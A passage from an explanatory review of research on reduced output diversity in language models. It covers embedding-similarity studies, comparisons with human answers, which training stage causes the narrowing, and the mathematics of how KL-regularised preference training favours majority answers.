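| Different ideas, identified by a language model | 54% | 20% |

A pair can thus pass the 0.8 threshold even if one answer compares time to a river and the other to a thief. The original pairs still passed it two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But each original pair came from a single model, while most comparison pairs came from two different models, so a model's typical style may explain part of the difference.

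Cosine similarity is also a weak guide to whether two particular answers share an idea. When one pair of answers shared an idea and another pair did not, the pair with the shared idea had the higher similarity about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers had no baseline. If model identity made no difference, those answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models, as in a random draw from the pool. Eight is closer to one, the count if the models' answers were completely separate, than to 22. To interpret it, researchers would need the same count for 25 writers known to be diverse.

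Schaeffer and colleagues did not dispute the basic measurement, and their own models had a similar average within-model similarity of 0.805. They disagreed with the original conclusion that the remedy must come from training, because rewording the prompt made the embeddings more varied, although it did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

In October 2026, after this reanalysis appeared, the original researchers published a revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* with more cautious wording. It now describes the two clusters as "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", acknowledges that pairs of unrelated answers are "not a matched baseline", and presents training as one part of a "multifaceted approach". The abstract still describes the effect as pronounced and the outputs of different models as strikingly similar.

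### How varied are people's answers?

The stricter baseline shows how similar two answers look when their ideas differ, but not how often people's ideas differ. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do so may be following human habit. Finding out requires human answers to the same prompts, which are now hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but did not use the results, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

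Davey and colleagues compared models' answers with people's using OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They selected 390 prompts in 13 languages that had about three human answers each, and sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 open models. The mean similarity was 0.857 between repeated answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

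Comparing one model with several people reflects how people use these systems, since someone who asks the same chatbot every time doesn't get the range of views they would get from several friends. The like-for-like comparison, between different models and different people, showed a gap of 0.093. The models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages, with Basque the exception.

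Davey and colleagues repeated the comparison between one model and several people, using two other embedding models and a measure of shared four-character sequences.

| Measure | One model, repeated | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Main embedding model | 0.857 | 0.657 |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 0.870 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Shared character sequences | 0.275 | 0.133 |
| Shared character sequences, first 500 characters | 0.268 | 0.130 |

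The last row is a check on length, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues did not run these checks on the comparison between different models and different people, so the gap of 0.093 is less certain. Their average for human answers is below the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues measured with the same embedding model for model answers with different ideas. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but it suggests that a shared style may make model answers look alike even when their ideas differ.

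The gap between models and people was larger in languages that a model was better at translating into. The smallest models sometimes wrote incoherent text in languages other than English, and this counted as variety when measured with embeddings. A high diversity score is therefore weak evidence of meaningful variety unless someone has checked that the answers make sense.

Other comparisons of models with people mostly agree. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after allowing for the structure of the answers. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared how models and people rated emotions on a six-point scale. The average correlation was 0.72 between models and 0.47 between models and people. But in some cases the models used the scale somewhat more evenly than people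 did.

### One-word answers

One-word answers can be compared exactly, without embeddings. The latest version of Parikh's census covers 105 models and 96 prompts, with eight attempts at each prompt. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. The models named the Sahara 99% of the time when asked for a desert and a hammer 95% of the time when asked for a tool. The median share for the top answer in a category was 58%. Answers varied most for virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up 23%. When asked to pick any word at all, the models chose *serendipity* 46% of the time.

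When Parikh asked for a tree without limiting the length of the reply, oak was still the first answer in 95% of replies, so the one-word limit does not create this pattern. The limit does affect names. Models that had to name a painter in one word favoured Picasso, while longer replies more often began with Vincent van Gogh.

Parikh also scores how conventional each model is. An answer's score is its surprisal given the answers of all the other models:

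surprisal = −log₂((c + 1)/(N + V))

Here c is how often the other models gave that answer, N is their total number of answers and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 keeps the surprisal of a completely new answer finite. If 760 of the other models' 800 answers are oak and there are ten different answers, oak scores 0.09 bits and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7 bits. Averages over all categories ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model.

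Some models with high scores are just less predictable. When Parikh set the temperature to 0, WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest of any model. Models that avoid the most common answer also tend to choose the same alternative. For example, when models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard.

Parikh could compare the models with surveys of American students from about 2004 for 20 of the categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 categories. Among the students, 14% named orange as their first fruit, but it appeared in only three of 828 model answers. The students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh counted only the first, so the tasks were not identical.

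Pooling eight answers per model with one per student could also distort the comparison. Parikh therefore gave each model one vote in the 14 categories with complete student data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The two groups had the same favourite in only five of the 14 categories.

Word frequency in English does not explain these choices either. The models' favourite was the most common word among the answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models had chosen among those answers in proportion to word frequency, their favourites would have had an average share of 12% instead of 63%. The training data could still be the cause, because a word's overall frequency is only a rough guide to how often people give it as an example of a tree or a tool.

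### Similar content in different words

Longer answers can be alike in some respects and different in others. Qiu and colleagues gave 18 models 279 open-ended prompts and calculated three average distances on each of their measures: between answers from the same model, between answers from different models and between random pairs from the whole collection. They combined them in the score

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

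A score of 1 means two models differ no more than repeated answers from one model do, and 0 means they differ as much as random pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had the highest score, at 0.91. Overlap in wording scored 0.34 and the way answers open scored 0.12, so phrasing and mannerisms remained largely specific to each model. The embedding score is probably too high, because most random pairs are answers to different prompts, the weak baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise.

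The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models from five families, with one release per family in each year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models fell by 10% when they measured it with embeddings, but rose by 9.6% when they matched answers sentence by sentence. The distance changed significantly on 21 measures, and it increased on 14 of them. Repetition within a model increased more consistently, on 17 of 22 measures. The models also differed in size and architecture, so these trends do not isolate the effect of newer training methods.

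### Hidden patterns in stories

Stories can score well on all these measures and still follow the same plot. For example, three stories might be about a lighthouse keeper, a beekeeper and a clockmaker, but in each the hero is grieving, finds an old letter and makes peace with the past. The vocabulary and setting change, and even a logical measure may find contradictions because the heroes have different names and jobs, but a reader would still notice the repetition. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes stories whose surface details vary while the plot stays the same. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) argues that word counts and embedding distances do not identify which properties of a story have become less varied.

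*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) measured narrative similarity more directly. Human readers and three automatic methods judged which of two stories was closer in narrative to a third. Across ten models, the models' stories were consistently more alike than the human-written ones.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined the emotional arcs and openings of stories written by language models. The models had been trained with methods meant to preserve variety, which earlier work had judged by vocabulary and embeddings. Variety in both arcs and openings still collapsed. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies slight preferences for certain arcs and openings. A developer who tracks only vocabulary and embeddings could therefore miss this loss of variety.

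## At which stage of training is variety lost?

Language models usually give less varied answers after developers have turned them into assistants, but researchers disagree about the cause. Preference training may reduce variety by steering models towards the answers that raters like best. Supervised fine-tuning, a step earlier, may also reduce it if the example answers are too narrow. Or the base model may already find some answers much more probable than others, and later training only makes this more visible.

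These explanations lead to different predictions. If preference training is the cause, a model should still be varied after supervised fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning data are the cause, broader data should preserve more variety. If the favourites are already in the base model, a suitable prompt should reveal them without further training.

### Three versions of Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras test the first two predictions on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They study three 7-billion-parameter versions trained from the same base model. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Instruct answers directly, and was fine-tuned on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of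 sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For the third, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about values. They removed the written reasoning and calculated the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's distance remained after each training stage, averaged over the tasks.

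| After this stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% | Skipped |
| DPO | 34% | 39% | Skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Think had lost 62% of the base model's variety before preference training began, which contradicts the first prediction. Instruct fits that prediction better, because DPO removed 23 percentage points, or more than a third of the variety the model still had. In Think, DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining variety.

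However, the developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, so variety fell to 38% and then rose to 62% when they trained the narrowed model on broader data. This suggests that fine-tuning can restore variety, but it doesn't show how much Instruct would have lost if it had started from the base model. The two sets of examples also differ in content and format, so the number of sources may not be the only reason for the difference in variety.

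The RL-Zero results show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make answers much more alike. But the RL-Zero models also improved much less than Instruct and Think. They solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems with a single answer, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Variety also depended on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

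The averages combine tasks with very different results. On the school mathematics problems, Instruct regained 21 points of variety during DPO and then lost 37 during reinforcement learning. On questions about contested values, Think and Instruct both ended with 22% of the base model's variety. On story prompts, the effective number of different answers fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for both, although a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's about 97% of the time.

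### Fewer errors or fewer alternatives?

Some of this loss is an improvement. If a base model gives four different wrong answers to a sum and the trained model gives none, the answers become more alike because the errors have gone. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a real loss of variety on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the average distance between all answers and the average distance between correct ones. If only the first distance falls, training has removed errors, but if both fall by the same amount, the correct answers have become more alike.

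They estimate that narrowing among correct answers explains 83% of the loss of variety on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on a set of programming problems called MBPP, and less than 10% on another called HumanEval. These percentages are rough. The distances in the paper's appendix imply a share of over 60% for MBPP. Distance can also be measured only on questions for which a model gives at least two correct answers, so the weaker base model's figures come from fewer and probably easier questions.

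Developers can often improve accuracy by sampling several answers and choosing the most common one, but this helps less when a model's correct answers become less varied. Choosing the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think was still more accurate with one answer than the base model was with 16.

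Researchers can't make the same separation for stories or questions about values, because they have no answer key for checking which of the missing answers were errors.

### Does the base model already have favourites?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled answers to the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* at each stage of training in two Olmo 3 models and two Tulu 3 models. The average similarity between answers from the same model was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning, and was between 0.81 and 0.84 by the end of training.

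They describe the later increase as modest, but similarity in the two Tulu 3 models rose by about 0.09 during DPO alone. That is substantial if, as Schaeffer and colleagues found, even answers with different ideas have a similarity of about 0.7. The comparison also leaves out the base models, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning created the similarity or the base models already had it.

Fortier and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, themselves. They used 950 general examples, none of which asked for a metaphor, and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". The metaphors taught the model the format but avoided the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope).

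The model still favoured certain images, such as a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia and a shadow for doubt. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of the 100 metaphors about it. Since the added examples contained none of these images, the preferences probably came from the base model. In a preliminary check, word frequency in the pretraining data was not enough on its own to predict them.

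In the next experiment, the researchers added a single metaphor about each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. The sixth most common image reached only 1% to 12% when it was added. Food images, such as time as a sandwich, did not spread at all, and 48% of the metaphors about time still used a river.

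Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify favourites but not introduce them. Another of their tests limits this conclusion to single examples, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it, less than 1% of the examples. A commercial fine-tuning set could easily contain more than seven similar answers to the same kind of request, so it may well create new favourites.

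Prompts alone could also make base models converge. The researchers asked three of them to complete sentences such as "Here is a metaphor about time: Time is", and the metaphors were mostly varied. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. Time was again an extreme example. For the other four topics, the most common image appeared in 16% to 56% of answers.

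These results support the third prediction, at least for metaphors. But the most common image sometimes changed between the base version of Llama, the researchers' fine-tuned version and the official assistant, so later training did more than strengthen an existing preference.

### Comparisons of base and instruct models

A more direct approach is to compare a base model with its official instruct version, which is trained to act as an assistant. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 factual questions and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of the questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B, and for 28.5% with the instruct version.

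Both versions share the same pretraining, so Liu attributes the difference to alignment, the training that follows. But Qwen's developers have not published a version from between the stages of alignment, so the comparison can't show which stage was responsible. To find out, Liu turned to two other model families, Zephyr and Tulu 3.

| Model and measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
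|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, questions with one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr, average number of groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3, questions with one group | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Tulu 3, average number of groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause, but these figures give only weak support. Zephyr's 1.5% and 4.0% are three and eight of 200 questions. The average number of groups fell about as much during supervised fine-tuning as during DPO. In Tulu 3, the average rose again in the last step, which also included reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Fortier and colleagues found that Tulu 3's answers became more alike after DPO, but they used different questions and compared meanings with embeddings, while Liu's grouping depends on wording.

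The result for Qwen also depends on how the test is run. In a smaller trial with 50 questions, raising the maximum answer length from 40 to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 32% to 8%. On a set of 790 questions, the share was 40% when Liu compared answers based on their characters and 79% based on their embeddings. The share also varied between models. It was 1% for the instruct version of Mistral 7B, the same as for Qwen's base model.

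Agreement is desirable for many of these questions. For example, all ten answers to "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?" were that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. More varied answers to this question would probably contain more mistakes.

Stories are a better test of unwanted narrowing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares several base models with their instruct versions on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The instruct versions' stories were substantially less varied, even when the prompt told the models to brainstorm first or write several different stories at once. Larger instruct models were mostly less varied than smaller ones.

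*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), by contrast, finds no statistically significant increase in stylistic divergence after instruction tuning in four pairs of models, and takes this as evidence that alignment does not make the problem worse. But with so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a real effect. In one pair, the average score rose from 8 to 105 and the change was still not significant.

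### How prompts, formats and temperature affect the comparison

How varied a base model's answers are depends heavily on the prompt. Fortier and colleagues showed this by giving a base model three sample metaphors before asking for one about time. After three familiar samples, 82% of the answers compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. After three less conventional ones, 27% used a river and 2% a thief, and the rest were spread over 26 other images. A researcher could therefore describe the same model as collapsed or varied, depending on the samples.

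Fine-tuning may reduce variety by teaching the model to always write as an assistant, whereas a base model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. Suppose that a sentence about drinks could come from a café menu, where the next word is "coffee" 90% of the time, or from a tea lover's blog, where it is "coffee" 10% of the time. If both sources are equally likely, the model should produce "coffee" half the time. If the prompt makes clear that the text is a menu, that rises to 90%, even though the model's probability of "coffee" for each source hasn't changed.

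The chat template, in which assistants normally receive each request, provides a strong clue of this kind. It uses special markers to separate the user's message from the reply. *The Price of Format* (2025) compares the standard template with a version that has meaningless markers and with a plain dialogue that only names the speakers, and finds that structured templates themselves reduce diversity. Its measures for news articles include length and number of sentences, so they partly reflect the text's form rather than its ideas.

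Changing the format after training may not restore variety. Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without writing out its reasoning, and on 12 of the 15 tasks the average distance between answers changed by less than 0.06. They conclude that the loss comes from the trained model, not the format. Summaries were an exception. On one of the three summarisation tasks, the distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, with a judge preferring 13% of them to a reference summary, down from 38%.

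With the plain completion prompt, base models also often ignored the requested pattern, so Fortier and colleagues had difficulty extracting the image automatically. They regard this messiness as part of the base models' diversity, but for a user who wants a usable metaphor, some of it would be failure.

Temperature matters less in these studies. Karouzos and colleagues sampled from every model at a temperature of 0.6, although 1.0 is recommended for the base model. At its recommended settings, the base model's average distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32, so using the same settings for all models slightly understated the loss of variety. When Fortier and colleagues raised the fine-tuned Llama's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2, the average share of the most common image fell from 39% to 28%, but the most common images did not disappear.

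### Can fine-tuning make a model more varied?

If a model learns the variety of its fine-tuning data, sufficiently varied data should also correct a model that is too uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models with the populations they were supposed to imitate. They measured variety with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

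C = Σ p²

C is 0.58 for the target, a 70/30 split between coffee and tea, and 0.82 for a model that answers coffee 90% of the time. The ratio of the model's value to the target's is 1.41. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and one below 1 means it is too varied.

A small training set can push the ratio either way. Suppose two models learn from small samples, and one ends up with 60% coffee and the other with 80%. Their average of 70% is exactly right, but their collision probabilities are 0.52 and 0.68, which average 0.60 instead of the correct 0.58. Such random errors make models slightly too uniform. A model that initially spreads its answers over many unlikely drinks is too varied until training corrects it. In experiments with small models and artificial languages, Skobelev and colleagues found errors in both directions.

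They also proved a limit on the size of the error:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target‖model)

KL here is the model's average surprisal minus the lowest average any model could achieve, measured with natural logarithms. It is 0.15 for the 90/10 drinks model, so the gap in collision probability can be at most 0.39, and the actual gap is 0.24. As a model gets closer to the target distribution, KL approaches zero, and so does the gap. Supervised fine-tuning therefore has no built-in tendency to collapse once a model has learned enough from representative data.

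To test this on human data, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruct models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose one of the answer options. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than roughly 3,000 examples, every model's median was within 10% of the correct value on every survey.

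The fourth model started close to the right level of variety, but a small amount of fine-tuning moved it further away. On the American General Social Survey, its ratio rose to 2.22 before more data brought it back towards 1. A developer with only a few hundred examples could therefore cause a collapse that more examples would have avoided.

The researchers repeated the test with human solutions to programming problems and compared the structure of the programs. Two models were initially too uniform and two were too varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. All four ratios moved closer to 1 after fine-tuning.

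A model can have the right amount of variety and still give answers in the wrong proportions. One that answers "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% has the same collision probability as the faithful model, which has those proportions reversed. These experiments also used unusually suitable data, in which many people answered the same question. Fine-tuning data for assistants often contain only one polished answer to each prompt, and a model that learns such data accurately will have little variety too.

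### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these findings are compatible. A base model can favour one metaphor and still give varied answers when the prompt doesn't make clear what kind of text should follow. If fine-tuning establishes what kind of text to write, the model's answers become much more uniform, which would produce a large gap between base and instruct versions like the one in Qwen. The gap alone doesn't show whether later training created the preference or revealed one the base model already had.

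The results on fine-tuning data also agree more than the papers' titles suggest. One odd metaphor among 980 examples did not change the model's habits, a handful of copies taught it a new habit, and thousands of survey answers changed how it distributed its responses. The effect depends on the amount and variety of the data and on the preferences the model already has. The claim that fine-tuning can never introduce a favourite is too strong.

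Preference training can reduce variety further, but how much depends on the earlier stages. DPO can't remove variety that is already gone, so its small effect on Think doesn't show that it would be harmless on a more varied model. DPO had a larger effect on Instruct, which is evidence that supervised fine-tuning isn't the only cause of the loss. Preference training can't be the only cause either, because Think lost variety before it began. Because the order of the stages affects the result, no single percentage can describe how much variety DPO or supervised fine-tuning removes in general.

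## Why does preference training favour the majority answer?

Preference training can make a model almost always give the answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer, even if the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly. The cause is the objective that both RLHF and DPO optimise, and an example with two possible answers can show how it works.

### From comparisons to rewards

Developers usually convert raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

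P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If a share p of raters prefers A, the gap is

r_A − r_B = ln(p/(1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of A. If 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea, the odds are 7 to 3 and coffee's score is 0.85 higher than tea's. With a 51/49 split, the gap is only 0.04.

A reward model learns these scores by making the raters' choices as probable as possible, and with enough comparisons it would find the gap of 0.85. The gap is the same whether 30% of raters always prefer tea or every rater prefers it 30% of the time, which is one reason it is hard to represent several groups with a single reward.

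### Maximising reward without a penalty

Suppose the language model answers coffee with probability q. Its expected reward is

q × r_coffee + (1 − q) × r_tea = r_tea + q × (r_coffee − r_tea)

If coffee's score is higher by any amount, the expected score rises steadily with q and reaches its maximum at q = 1. A 51/49 preference therefore becomes a 100/0 split in the model's answers, for the same reason that always guessing coffee maximises accuracy. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) start from the observation that plain reward maximisation unavoidably collapses a language model's output.

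### The solution with a KL penalty

RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If π is the new model and π_ref the reference, it maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. With two drinks, let a be the reference model's probability of coffee and Δ the reward gap. Leaving out the constant r_tea, the objective is

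qΔ − β[q ln(q/a) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − a))]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(a/(1 − a)) + Δ/β

The new odds of coffee are thus the reference odds times exp(Δ/β). The same calculation for any number of answers gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

In the coffee example, exp(Δ) is 7/3, so the new odds are the reference odds times (7/3)^(1/β). If the reference model also answers coffee 70% of the time and β is 1, the new odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4, a split of about 84/16. If β is 0.5, the raters' odds are squared and the split is about 93/7. The table shows the share of coffee answers for other combinations, always with 70% of raters preferring coffee.

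| Penalty | Reference 30% coffee | Reference 50% coffee | Reference 70% coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 40% | 60% | 78% |
| β = 1 | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| β = 0.5 | 70% | 84% | 93% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.95% | 99.98% | 99.99% |

Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading explains the last column. The reference model is the prior, and the reward is new evidence. If the reference model learned its 70/30 split from the same population that supplied the raters, the calculation counts the same majority twice. The trained model then favours the majority drink more than 70% of the time at every value of β, although it comes close to 70% when β is very large because the model barely changes. Starting from a reference model split evenly between the two drinks gives the correct 70/30 split at β = 1.

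In practice β is much smaller. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to the power of 10 to 100. In its example, an 80/20 preference becomes 99.9999% at β = 0.1. Even a 51/49 preference becomes about 98/2 at β = 0.01 if the reference is evenly split. These figures assume that the rewards keep their Bradley–Terry scale. Halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so values of β from different systems are not always comparable.

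DPO has the same optimum. It rearranges the formula for that optimum to treat β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of an answer. If 70% of the comparisons favour coffee, DPO adjusts the model until this implied reward is 0.85 higher for coffee than for tea. At β = 0.1, the log odds of coffee over tea have to rise by 8.5 from their value in the reference model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer with a nonzero probability under the reference model still has one after training. But that probability can be too small to matter in practice. If the reference model suggests tea 30% of the time and β = 0.1, the trained model would suggest it about once in 11,000 replies.

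### Preference collapse

In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania led by Jiancong Xiao named the extreme case "preference collapse", in which training with human feedback practically disregards minority preferences. They trace the problem to the reference model, whose existing preferences can outweigh those of the raters. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer tea, but the reference model answers coffee 99% of the time. With β = 1, the odds of coffee are 99 × 3/7 ≈ 42 to 1, so the trained model still answers coffee about 98% of the time, even though most raters prefer tea.

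*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference training, uses the term differently, for the collapse to the highest-scoring answer when there is no penalty. The answer preferred by a minority of raters loses out in that case too, but adding a penalty would help, whereas in Xiao's case the penalty is part of the problem.

A better reward model prevents neither kind of collapse. The calculations above already assume a reward model that is exactly right, and further comparisons would only confirm the gap of 0.85. Skobelev and colleagues found that more data corrected the variety of fine-tuned models, but they point out that these distortions from preference training persist however much preference data developers collect.

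Reference models are often as lopsided as in the 99% example, at least between individual texts. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of one half, an answer that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely. When Xiao's group sampled pairs of answers, the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model was much less one-sided. Comparing individual texts probably overstates the problem for opinions, because a model can word the same opinion in many ways, and the opinion's probability is the total across all of them.

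### Preference matching

The group's remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy:

maximise E[r(y)] + H(π)

For the two drinks, setting the derivative to zero now gives ln(q/(1 − q)) = Δ. The odds are 7 to 3 regardless of the reference model's probabilities, so the output is split 70/30. With more than two answers, each answer y has a probability proportional to exp(r(y)).

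However, the reference model also keeps the text readable. Most possible sequences of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model trained on real answers may not score nonsense low enough. On OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, pure preference matching produced unnatural text with a perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal per token) of about 2,300, compared with 7 for standard RLHF. A conditional version therefore applies the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold. Elsewhere, it keeps a penalty for departing from the reference model.

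With suitable thresholds, the conditional version reduced the mismatch between the model's and the reward model's preferences by 29% to 41%. On Llama 2 7B with β = 1, for example, the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57, which was still far from zero. Although the model moved closer to the raters' preferences, its text usually became less varied, as measured by entropy. Its answers also became about twice as long or longer.

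Matching also applies to individual texts rather than the ideas in them. Suppose raters like nine coffee suggestions and one tea suggestion equally well. All ten texts get the same probability, so the model suggests coffee 90% of the time even though the raters don't prefer it to tea.

Slocum and colleagues tested a related method on a newer model, Mistral 7B. They start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two terms:

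−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

The entropy H(π) rewards variety, while the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) penalises text that the reference model finds unlikely. In standard training, a developer who lowers β to gain more reward also lowers the bonus for variety. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy term its own weight, α, and has the solution

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

If the reference model and the raters both favour coffee 70/30, training with α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives a split of about 72/28, while standard training gives more than 99.9% coffee.

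In chat tests, the method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a higher temperature on all nine combinations of measures. It beat every other sampling method tested on six of the nine. On hard school mathematics problems, it outperformed standard DPO by 10% with 128 attempts per problem, and it matched DPO's result with 84. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The method also made the models less overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

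These tests mostly measured variety, accuracy and confidence, so they don't show that the method reproduces the raters' actual shares. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with settings between standard training and full proportionality, because quality began to fall as they increased α further.

Maximising expected reward pushes a model towards one answer. The usual KL penalty is too weak to stop this, and it pulls the model towards the reference model's proportions of answers rather than the raters'. Two accounts agree on this mathematics but differ on what causes the loss of diversity. One describes the KL penalty as the cause, although removing it would make the collapse complete. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure comes from maximising expected reward and that the penalty only opposes it.

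### Do raters prefer familiar text?

So far the reward has reflected only what raters think of the answers' merits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. (The title refers to their prompting remedy.) They draw on psychological research which found that people like things they have seen often and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They use the reference model's probability as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

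r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias, not the entropy weight of Slocum and colleagues. Inserting this reward into the KL solution gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises the reference probabilities to the power γ. This has the same effect on their shares as dividing the temperature by γ. If α = β, γ is 2, and a 70/30 split in the reference model becomes 84/16, although neither drink is better. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6, and coffee's share rises above 99%. Typicality bias would therefore strengthen favourites that the base model already has, such as the river in metaphors about time.

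Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair sharing a prompt and a correctness rating, and found that raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B measured typicality and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did. Both estimates had a margin of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

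It is less clear whether this is a bias. One of two equally correct answers may be better organised or easier to follow, and such text may also be more predictable, so raters who find it more helpful could be responding to its quality. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they come from average probabilities per token and a rating scale for helpfulness, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer and the reward model's own scale. *Verbalized Sampling* therefore gives good evidence that raters and base models favour the same kind of text, but not good evidence of how much this sharpens a model's output.

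### When does the objective aim at a single answer?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, extend the argument to reinforcement learning in general, including tasks with checkable answers. Dividing the KL solution for one answer by that for another removes Z and leaves

ln(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = ln(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

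They call a solution multimodal if all high-reward answers have high probability, and they identify two common settings in which it is not.

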